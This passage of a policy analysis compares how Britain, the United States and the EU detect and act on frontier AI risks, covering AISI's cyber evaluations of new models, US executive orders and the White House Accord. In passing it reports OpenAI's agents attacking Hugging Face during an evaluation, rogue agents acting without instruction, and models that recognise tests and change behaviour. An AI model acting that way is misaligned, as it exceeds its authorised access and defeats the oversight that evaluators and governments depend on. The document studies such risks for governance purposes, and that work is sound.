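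The best-documented route for a finding leads to the Prime Minister. On 29 November 2026, AISI's two directors wrote to Burnham about the growing risks of AI. The institute published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) the next day, and Burnham read its central judgement to a committee of MPs. The directors wrote that they believe, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

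Burnham responded by announcing his AI Cabinet Committee on the day AISI published the letter. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says that the institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, and that Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries. TRT Haber, the Turkish state broadcaster, reports in *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened network in the Zero Energy test, and that Burnham had received the results at least a day before the public did.

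It is hard to tell how much of this was the institute's doing. An attack had crippled the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, which would have made the Prime Minister read letters about AI with unusual care. Personal connections have mattered too. Under Burnham's predecessor, Keir Starmer, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. With such an arrangement, a warning can reach the Prime Minister in minutes, but the arrangement lasts only as long as the appointment.

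Regulators and smaller public bodies are less certain to receive AISI's findings. AISI keeps much of its research private and shares it only with certain agencies and companies. This is sensible for a method of defeating safeguards, which criminals could use, but a regulator outside that group may not know that a finding exists and so can't ask for it.

An institute that everyone may call on also has to choose whom to answer first. The Business and Trade Committee (2026), a committee of MPs, complained in September that a meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months. The delay may have been reasonable, since briefing MPs is less urgent than helping a hospital under attack. But it shows how quickly requests can outrun a staff of a hundred. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) praises the institute but advises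 against overstretching its technical staff, for instance by having the institute fund research or lead the use of AI across the public sector.

### Claude Mythos Preview as a test of speed

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but withheld it from the public because of its hacking ability. AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement.

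The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In the first, the model had to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. It succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025.

The second test was closer to a real attack. AISI had built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimated that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

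With 3 successes in only 10 attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 11 to 60 per cent. But the exact rate matters less because an attacker can try again. At a success rate of 30 per cent, five independent attempts would give an 83 per cent chance of at least one success.

The test was easier than an attack on a real network, where each failed attempt might alert somebody. The test network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once it had access to the network. The model failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. But it got stuck in the simulation's ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak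 evidence that power stations are safe.

The test could also have understated the model's ability, because AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt and the model was still making progress when it reached that limit.

Six days from announcement to publication is fast for a public body, but the testers probably had a head start. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that a government spokesman told the House of Lords in June that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos before its release. That makes the six days less impressive, but it strengthens the case for early access, since an institute that had to wait for the announcement would have needed longer.

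Security experts cited the findings widely. The voluntary advice for other organisations was to install updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep good logs, with help from the NCSC's Cyber Essentials scheme.

AISI has not always published results so early. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about two weeks before AISI published the Zero Energy results, although AISI had tested a pre-launch version. OpenAI said the released model had stricter safeguards than that version. For the government, the publication date matters less than when ministers and the NCSC learn of a result privately, which the public record rarely shows.

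### The American task force

The United States tried to pool its expertise while leaving the experts where they were. In November 2024 the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department formed the TRAINS Taskforce, short for Testing Risks of AI for National Security. The institute took the chair. U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members:

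- the Department of Defense, with its office for data and AI and the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence;
- ten national laboratories and the ministry that owns them, the Department of Energy;
- the Department of Homeland Security, with its agency for cyber defence and infrastructure;
- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research body.

The agencies were to study nuclear, radiological, chemical, biological and cyber risks, as well as critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Each would lend its specialists and equipment. Together they would develop new ways to test models, assess risks to national security and carry out red-team exercises.

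This design is attractive for weapons risks because the Energy Department's laboratories already have nuclear scientists, secure buildings and clearances that a civilian institute would need many years to acquire. The institute would contribute its methods and its contacts with developers. However, the chair of a task force can't reassign another department's scientists. The director of the British institute can move a tester from biology to cyber work immediately, but an American director would need the Pentagon's agreement to move one of its staff. The task force's first members also included no financial regulator, though the membership was expected to grow.

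The task force was politically vulnerable. It carried out a presidential memorandum on national security, and the institute that chaired it existed because of an executive order by President Biden. In the week of the launch, MeriTalk, a news service on government technology, warned that the institute could be in jeopardy if the incoming Trump administration scrapped that order. Members of Congress were trying to write the institute into law. The institute survived the change of president and is now called CAISI, but its budget is a small fraction of the British institute's. Because the task force relies on the institute to convene it and supply its methods, any weakness in the institute also weakens the task force.

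Britain's arrangement is less different than its budget suggests. AISI is a directorate of a ministry, and ministers could again change its name and emphasis by announcement, as they did in 2025.

### Can an institute without powers do the job?

Critics of this view object that an institute without legal powers sees only what developers choose to show it and cannot make anyone act on its findings. According to the New York Times report, AISI's researchers do not learn how the leading companies train their models. They can observe what a model does in a test, but have less evidence about why. This matters for the institute's research on whether models recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour, because a good result from a model that does so may mean very little.

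Events in September 2026 strengthened the objection. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a limited group of approved partners, and AISI did not receive it. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this was the first time the institute had been excluded from pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official said that the US government wanted to secure its own systems first, and that this had been its policy with every new frontier model.

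A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, which draws on Bloomberg's report, treats the request as a change of policy. The British government insisted that AISI was still working closely with Washington and both companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, though they seem to be counting from Politico's report. AISI had already been without Mythos 5.1 for more than three weeks by then.

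A British law would probably not have helped in this case. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. An American company would also be likely to follow a White House request over a conflicting British order. The episode is better evidence that Britain depends on a foreign government than that voluntary agreements with companies are unreliable.

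Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, told a parliamentary committee that the institute could still test a range of models that represented jumps in capability across the industry, and noted that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Missing one model is tolerable if competitors reach similar abilities within months of one another, but much less so if that model is the first to have a dangerous ability, because a warning would be most valuable in the months before the others catch up.

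Defenders of the institute reply that voluntary access let it start testing quickly. Within months of its creation, AISI was testing models before their release. The government elected in 2024 promised legislation on the most powerful AI, but Ritchie and colleagues noted in July 2025 that it had not yet delivered any. If AISI had waited for legal powers, it would have missed the models of those years and the practice it gained from testing them.

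They also argue that testers who cannot punish a company learn more from it. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, said that companies try to fix the problems his team finds and report back. If the same team could impose fines, each company would probably have its lawyers check every answer and would volunteer nothing. This is plausible, and it fits the help that engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI have given AISI. But the evidence comes mostly from people with an interest in the arrangement, and there is no similar body with the power to punish to compare it with. Companies also lose little by cooperating while the flaws are easy to fix, and they might be less willing if AISI found one that should delay a profitable launch by six months.

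The reply is weaker on the power to make others act. The institute can persuade a developer, inform a minister or give the NCSC material for a warning. But if the developer refuses to act, no British regulator described so far has clear authority over it. The Bloomberg columnist would give AISI itself "real authority", modelled on that of the American aviation regulator. Orders could then follow tests more quickly, but the friendly testers would become inspectors. Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible regulator for the development of the most advanced AI. If that regulator were a separate body, it could demand access and order changes while the institute kept to testing.

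Even with perfect access before release, testers would miss some risks. Wallich pointed out that some appear only once companies and agencies are using a system. Others appear while the developer is still working on the model. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own evaluations, and a test of the finished product would have come too late to prevent that. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient after that attack (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

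The government answered part of this concern in the October Budget by funding new organisations. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, it will spend £40 million on a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate and respond to rogue agents, £70 million on a centre at the NCSC to find weaknesses in the country's networks, and £165 million on a biosecurity initiative. Each has a clearer job than an institute that serves the whole of government. But they will need many of the same rare specialists as AISI, and recruiting them from the institute would undo part of what the government built it to achieve.

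## Third view: security agencies and the head of government should lead

In September 2026, a request from the White House was enough to interrupt the British institute's access to new American models. No regulator or testing institute has such influence over AI companies. Supporters of this view want governments to use this influence against catastrophic risks. Security agencies would judge the most dangerous models, and the head of government would direct everyone else.

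The United States has gone furthest in this direction. Since June 2026, and without a new law, President Trump has ordered a classified test for frontier models, put the country's intelligence chief in charge of a task force and obtained safety promises from six companies.

### The case for leading from the White House

Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), rests on the premise that advanced AI raises national security questions and that departments need to coordinate their response. A model that finds unknown flaws in software is as useful to a foreign intelligence service as to a defender. Jay Clayton, who oversees the American intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence, sees AI development as a race. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal, according to Hindustan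 Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. He thinks a country in the lead can deal better with the dangers, especially those from its adversaries.

This is convincing for cyber defence, because whoever has the model first can fix the flaws first. It is less convincing for an agent that disobeys its maker, since the leading country faces that danger before anyone else has experience with it.

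Much of the evidence is also secret. A realistic test of whether a model could break into a military network might reveal how the network is defended, so few people should see it. The National Security Agency (NSA) is well placed to run such a test. *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide from Horizon, which places technical experts in federal offices, describes the NSA's pool of cyber specialists as one of the government's deepest. The agency's director also leads the military's Cyber Command and is responsible for the security of classified and military networks. One official can therefore compare a test result with intelligence about foreign hackers and with the state of American defences.

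The argument for having the President's office lead is that it can act quickly. Horizon's guide covers more than a dozen departments, agencies and White House offices that have a role in AI security, and one department can't normally give orders to another. On the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called together the heads of the largest banks. The Treasury had not been a leader on AI policy until then, but as a senior minister with access to the President, Bessent did not have to wait for a committee to assign him the task.

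However, Horizon warns that power can shift quickly inside the White House. This makes planning difficult. The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly led much of the drafting of the June order, but it has only a few dozen staff and had just lost some of its AI staff.

### The order of 2 June

Trump nearly signed the order in May, but the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft after inviting top AI executives, according to Lennett (2026) in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had reportedly intervened. The lobbying firm BGR compared the two versions in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found two notable changes. The May draft would have let the government examine a new model for up to 90 days, and the signed order allows 30. Some people in the industry had pushed for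 14. The signed order also adds the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the drafters of the test must consult.

The order sets out this procedure:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and set a threshold.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development passes the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA. A model that passes is a "covered frontier model".
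3. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, so the public may have to wait longer. This order of events favours defenders. CISA is also meant to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. If that works, a small water company could search its own software for flaws before criminals can buy the same model.

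Every step that involves a developer is voluntary. The order also rules out using its provisions on frontier models to require a licence, permit or approval before release. In the House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), supporters in Congress describe the benefit as an "early look" at powerful models, which is fair. If the NSA found something alarming in the fourth week, no official could use the order to extend the review or stop the launch. The government would have gained a few weeks to repair its own systems and a chance to persuade the company to wait.

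The test also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold, no matter how useful it was to someone making a weapon.

The order's commands go to government departments. The Pentagon and the committee responsible for classified systems had 30 days to prioritise cyber defence, and CISA was to issue binding directives to civilian agencies. The Treasury was to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws, and the Attorney General was to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But CISA had lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director, according to Horizon, so it may struggle to do its share.

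### The memorandum for the security agencies

Three days later Trump signed a companion document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies with security work. It is mainly about using AI. The agencies are to adopt the most advanced models quickly, adapt commercial and open-source systems to their needs, make sure those systems are reliable and controllable, and hold commanders and agency heads accountable for how AI is used.

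Some of its instructions directly concern catastrophic risk. Within 120 days, the NSA's AI Security Center and several departments were to form partnerships with willing companies to protect the companies' models from theft and copying. These partnerships could include joint red-team exercises and help with vetting staff. The Director of National Intelligence was to prioritise collecting and analysing intelligence on foreign AI that threatens the country. By early October, the Pentagon and the Director were to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. The government was also to create a reserve of outside AI experts.

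The memorandum defines "AI incident response" but assigns no task under that name. A classified annex, due by early September, may assign one.

NSPM-11 also uses the government's power as a customer. Agencies must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. One policy is that no company should be able to disable or materially change a system that the armed forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, link this policy to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. Anthropic had refused to drop contract terms barring the use of its model for lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk.

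So the government uses its strongest power over a developer mostly to secure access to its products. The agencies that judge whether a model is dangerous are also under orders to make the newest models available to their own staff "without delay". India's electronics ministry has a similar conflict of interest. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, reads the memorandum more generously, as requiring both speed and safeguards. That could work if testers can delay a purchase, but they will need some protection when their commanders want the model quickly.

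### The voluntary framework

The officials had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework through which companies would submit their models. A White House official told Axios that they finished on time (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). But the White House planned to give the details only to participating companies and not to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had still not released the text on 10 September.

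Information about the participants comes from the press. According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies that met officials on 4 August, and those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement. Microsoft also attended. People familiar with the plans told Semafor that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that day (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Agreeing to the framework did not commit a company to submit any particular model later.

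According to Nolan's sources, the framework covers closed models that are state of the art and present a national security risk, but one source said officials had not clearly defined either condition. The sources also said that, under the framework, companies should submit a model as close to launch as possible. Officials from several agencies would then review it in a secure environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employee access.

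Testing a nearly finished model shows more accurately what the public will get, but it leaves less time to make changes. A company can also use a powerful model internally for months before launch, and outside testers seldom see what the model does there. If the reports are right, the government would restrict some of this use by employees during the review, but not in the months before it.

The framework appears to exclude open-weight models, including the releases from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that most worry US officials. A voluntary American scheme could hardly have bound Chinese companies anyway, so the exclusion matters more for American firms that publish open weights. Some of them fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

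### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate the federal government's work on AI. Clayton is the chair. He has three vice-chairs:

- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law;
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer;
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the civilian workforce.

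The four leaders report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to MeriTalk. Hindustan Times' account of the Wall Street Journal report lists Vice President JD Vance, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Bessent and Wiles among the members. Sacks and Condoleezza Rice, a former Secretary of State, take part from outside the government.

Other officials obey these people. The Force outranks India's coordinating group because it includes the heads of the Pentagon and the Treasury. If a warning reached it, its members could commit soldiers, money and staff without asking anyone except the President. But they have very little time. Clayton, for example, also runs the intelligence agencies. In addition, none of the named leaders or members heads the Commerce Department, whose institute tests frontier models.

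Trump's announcement did not divide the work among the four leaders, though their offices suggest one way to do so. Michael can represent military research, Ferguson has powers over companies that deceive consumers, and Kupor is already responsible for recruiting technical experts. Clayton would bring in the intelligence agencies. Trump said the Force should talk to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, critical infrastructure providers and AI companies.

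Semafor's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reported that the Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October, which started a 120-day period. Counted from that date, the period ends on 12 February 2027. The Force will mainly produce a report on the risks and opportunities of AI and the government's responsibility for them. According to the Journal, the charter leaves industry primarily responsible for managing the risks. The Force will review how the government learns of hacks, breaches and other incidents, and recommend ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers. After the 120 days, the Force can continue its work, or an agency can take over its functions.

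At the first meeting, members commissioned a separate risk assessment from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other uses with both civilian and military value, and the control of models and accountability for them. This is much broader than the cyber threshold in the June order. But Sacks co-chairs the council, and Horizon listed Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, as a member in June. Huang knows the technology very well, but his company sells the chips on which frontier models run and would lose a great deal of money if the assessment found that companies should slow down.

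### Prosecutors and AI

Trump prefers to address AI misuse through existing law. In September he said the government would be "looking for BAD" through the criminal and civil justice system. A Justice Department memorandum of 13 October set up a task force to organise that work, and the department announced it on 5 November, according to National Law Review (2026).

The task force is to coordinate criminal and civil cases involving AI, prevent conflicts between offices and recommend priorities. It will also be the department's main contact with Clayton's Force, take over the work of an AI task force that the Attorney General announced in January, and draft guidance for prosecutors. Two senior officials lead it, and the FBI and the department's National Security Division have representatives on it. When the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation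 and before they bring charges or settle. They do not appear to need its approval, but National Law Review expects the extra step to slow investigations.

This arrangement makes sense for catching foreign spies and criminal gangs that use AI. The FBI can get warrants and arrest people, which no AI safety institute can do. But a prosecutor normally acts after a crime, and the threat of prosecution does little to deter someone willing to release a virus. It is also unclear whom to charge when an AI agent breaks into another company's systems during a test. Computer crime laws mostly depend on what a person intended, and the developer may have intended only to measure the agent's skills.

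### The White House Accord and its first deadlines

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement, covers misbehaving agents among other subjects. Trump signed it on 29 September with six executives, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Amazon founder Jeff Bezos and the chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended the event but did not sign.

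Each signatory promised four layers of control:

- technical controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and keep it from breaking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them again;
- an independent committee of the board that receives both sets of findings and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

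The last layer could be the most useful, because a board committee can overrule both the sales department and the safety engineer, who often has less influence than sales when he or she finds a problem the week before a launch. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord provides for no common auditor or testing method. Two companies could therefore pass audits of very different quality.

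Members of the Force met the signatories on 3 December and set dates, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA (2026). By 31 December the companies are to form their internal teams and hire their outside auditors. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for their controls and "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance.

The technical controls come later. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes at length the White House text, in which the companies promise only to announce "a roadmap and timeline" for these controls by the end of December. A company could therefore meet every deadline while the controls were still months away. The auditors are also due a month before the standards, so they may have little to audit against at first, although a good auditor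 could help write the standards.

The White House statement also mentioned cryptography, the mathematics that protects secret messages and payments. Officials and companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". Leadership from the centre can give banks and hospitals one judgement like this instead of six, but they have to take it on trust unless the government also publishes its reasons.

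### Whether anyone can give a company an order

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment as a sign of attention at the highest level. But he complained that nobody knew what authority the new role had, or whether it included writing safety standards or reviewing the most advanced models. In his view, the administration had resisted meaningful safeguards without offering a serious alternative.

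The documents and reports since June answer him in part:

| Arrangement | Who must obey it | What a company risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|
| Order of 2 June | Federal departments | No penalty, but possibly contracts and early access to other firms' models |
| NSPM-11 | Security agencies | Its contracts with those agencies |
| Super Intelligence Force | No company, as far as is known | The displeasure of the President's closest officials |
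| Justice Department task force | Federal prosecutors | Prosecution or a civil suit, if it has broken an existing law |
| White House Accord | Nobody, in law | Embarrassment |

The administration replies that it doesn't need a new regulator. Clayton told the Journal that he expects mechanisms to develop through dialogue, as in other industries, and Trump points to the courts. The executive can also apply older powers to AI. In June, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model.

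This reply is stronger than it first appears, because companies have reasons to please the White House. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) advises developers that staying out of the framework could hurt their chances of winning government contracts or becoming trusted partners. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes the order as voluntary only in form. Adam Thierer of R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, goes further, calling the result a "de facto licensing regime".

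Warner and Thierer could both be right. Informal pressure works best on the most cooperative companies, which are probably the least worrying ones. A company that wants federal contracts may feel obliged to do whatever officials suggest, with no law limiting their demands. But if a company that cares less about those contracts decided to release a model against the NSA's advice, officials would have to search older laws for a way to stop it.

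### Promises without penalties

The Accord carries no penalties, and the companies need not publish their audit results, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". The text leaves open the possibility that some of its measures could later become law.

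Nguyen takes self-regulation seriously but wants much more from it. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), he predicts that Clayton will let the six companies form a self-regulatory organisation, a private body through which an industry writes its own rules. Clayton knows this model well from having chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulator of American stockbrokers.

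Nguyen thinks nobody will trust six companies that define safety, choose what to measure and judge themselves. He would add members from finance, health care, government laboratories and public interest groups, and let them appeal to an official overseer if their demands are rejected. A national laboratory such as Sandia could tell the companies which dangers matter most to the security agencies. He would also give allied bodies such as Britain's AISI an early chance to comment.

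Nguyen attributes FINRA's legitimacy to its thousands of members and to the public-interest directors on its board. But federal law also requires most brokers who deal with the public to join, and FINRA can fine them or expel them from the business. An AI company, by contrast, could leave Nguyen's organisation whenever a rule became expensive. He expects the Force to consider whether the government needs further legal powers over such a body. Without them, the organisation would depend on goodwill, as the Accord does.

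### Secrecy

Critics object to the unpublished framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said that a rulebook to protect the public does not work if only technology companies know its contents. Lori Trahan, a House Democrat who co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, wants oversight in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns more generally against accepting high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith".

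The White House declined to comment when Axios asked about its decision. The government has good reason to keep the test itself secret, since a published test would show attackers what the NSA fears and let developers train their models to score below the threshold. That reasoning hardly applies to the rules on who can take part, how the government protects companies' secrets and how it picks trusted partners. A small company that was not at the August meeting has to decide whether to submit its model under terms it has not read. Allied governments do not know whether they could qualify for early access.

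In October the Commerce Department's institute, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act without instruction, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. This shows that the NSA can work publicly on AI when it wants to.

Civil liberties groups worry about how the agencies themselves will use AI. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), a statement from the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argues that NSPM-11 only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. The memorandum does forbid unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, and it makes commanders responsible for obeying that rule. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, sees more continuity with President Biden's policy than change and likes this language, but he questions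 whether people will trust this White House to carry it out. Secrecy makes trust harder, because outsiders can't check whether commanders have obeyed the rules.

### What the next president could undo

Trump has shown how easily a president can remove such a structure. NSPM-11 rescinded and replaced Biden's memorandum on AI and national security, which was the basis for the TRAINS Taskforce. AGORA, a database of AI policies, lists Biden's main AI order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, as defunct. A successor could cancel the June order, dissolve the Force and ignore the Accord on the first day in office.

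A president can also lose interest without cancelling anything. Trump has repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax", according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. In Britain, by contrast, Burnham took his institute's warning seriously. Both countries have arranged for their leaders to hear directly from people who understand the risk, but this is of limited use if the leader doubts what they say. The order and the Force may still work under a sceptical president, because Clayton, Bessent and Wiles can do a lot on their own, though they would probably need his support for anything that hurt a major company.

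Supporters could reply that being easy to undo also makes the structure easy to improve. Frontier models changed more between June and December 2026 than most laws do in a decade, and Congress would have needed far longer than 60 days to design a test. The Force's charter also allows it to be housed permanently in an agency, and Trump left open the possibility of making the Accord law.

Nguyen wants Congress to start sooner. In June he proposed putting the main elements of NSPM-11 into the next defence and intelligence legislation, including its rules on assurance and accountability, the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, and money for independent testing. Companies and allies could then rely on those rules after an election. The agencies would also keep the staff and computers they need for the tests, as long as Congress kept paying for them.

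## Fourth view: the law should fix duties and powers in advance

Nguyen would have Congress write into law what a president has already built. Supporters of the fourth view would instead start with a law that settles who must report a danger, who must assess it and who may intervene, before anybody knows whose interests those rules will hurt.

### When interests clash

A voluntary arrangement works well while everyone wants roughly the same thing. AISI tested Anthropic's models before release for almost two years, but then did not receive Mythos 5.1. In India, the RBI would probably listen to a warning about banking software. But if the repair meant shutting down payments for a day, the banks would ask for more evidence, and no rule limits how long they could argue.

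Developers have the most to lose from a warning, because it may delay their own product. In 2026, developers told a committee of British MPs that they would not release unsafe models, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. But each company sets its own safety threshold and judges whether its own models meet it. Former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives that can discourage staff from raising concerns.

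A legal duty helps the people inside a company who want to be careful. If the law requires companies to report near misses, a safety engineer who has seen one no longer has to argue for reporting it. Caution also puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its competitors have to be equally careful.

### Who does what under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, is the fullest example of this approach. Much of it regulates particular uses of AI, as Indian regulators do, but one chapter applies to the developers of general-purpose models. These developers must document each model, explain its abilities and limits to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material.

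Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test their models, including by attacking them; assess and reduce the risks; report serious incidents by set deadlines; and protect the models and their hardware from cyberattack (Arab 48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic). The Commission can add a model trained with less computation if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

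Four kinds of body share the work:

- The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises the developers of general-purpose models.
- The AI Board has one representative from each member state. It advises the Commission and helps national authorities to apply the Act in the same way.
- The scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and can send it formal warnings.
- National market surveillance authorities enforce the rules on AI systems in their own countries.

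National authorities can ask the panel for help when a case is too technical for their own staff. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees, the Commission assigns three experts to the case. A small country can therefore use specialists it could not hire, much as a British regulator might turn to AISI.

The AI Office differs from its counterparts in Britain and India mainly in having legal powers over the companies that make the models. The Commission also decides on enforcement without a vote of the member states, so a government cannot block action against a company it is proud of.

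The panel is more independent of industry than India's expert committee, where trade bodies hold half the seats. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the panel's rules and excludes anyone who works for an AI provider or has a contract with one that could affect their independence. Members serve for two years at a time and must publish their interests. At least four-fifths must come from the EU, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein, which leaves up to a fifth of the places for experts from other countries, such as Britain and the United States.

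### The qualified alert, step by step

The panel can issue a qualified alert on either of two grounds, which the European Commission's *Article 90* sets out in full. It must have reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that the model meets the conditions for systemic risk. Suspicion is a low standard, and sensibly so, because the experts will seldom have enough access to a model to prove anything. The procedure is as follows:

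1. Any member of the panel can decide to prepare an alert. If at least three members ask, the chair can arrange a hearing to gather evidence from outsiders.
2. The panel votes. An alert needs a simple majority of all the members, which means 31 votes when all 60 seats are full.
3. The panel sends the alert through a secure channel. It must give a point of contact at the company, the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, along with anything else the panel thinks relevant.
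4. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. If it asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until that information arrives.
5. If the AI Office decides to act, it must first inform the Board. Three panel members then advise the Commission on the measures. Otherwise the AI Office closes the alert.

The Act specifies several things that India's arrangements leave open. It defines what justifies a warning, names the office that receives it and sets a deadline for a decision. The warning also reaches a body that can act against the developer, without passing through a second committee.

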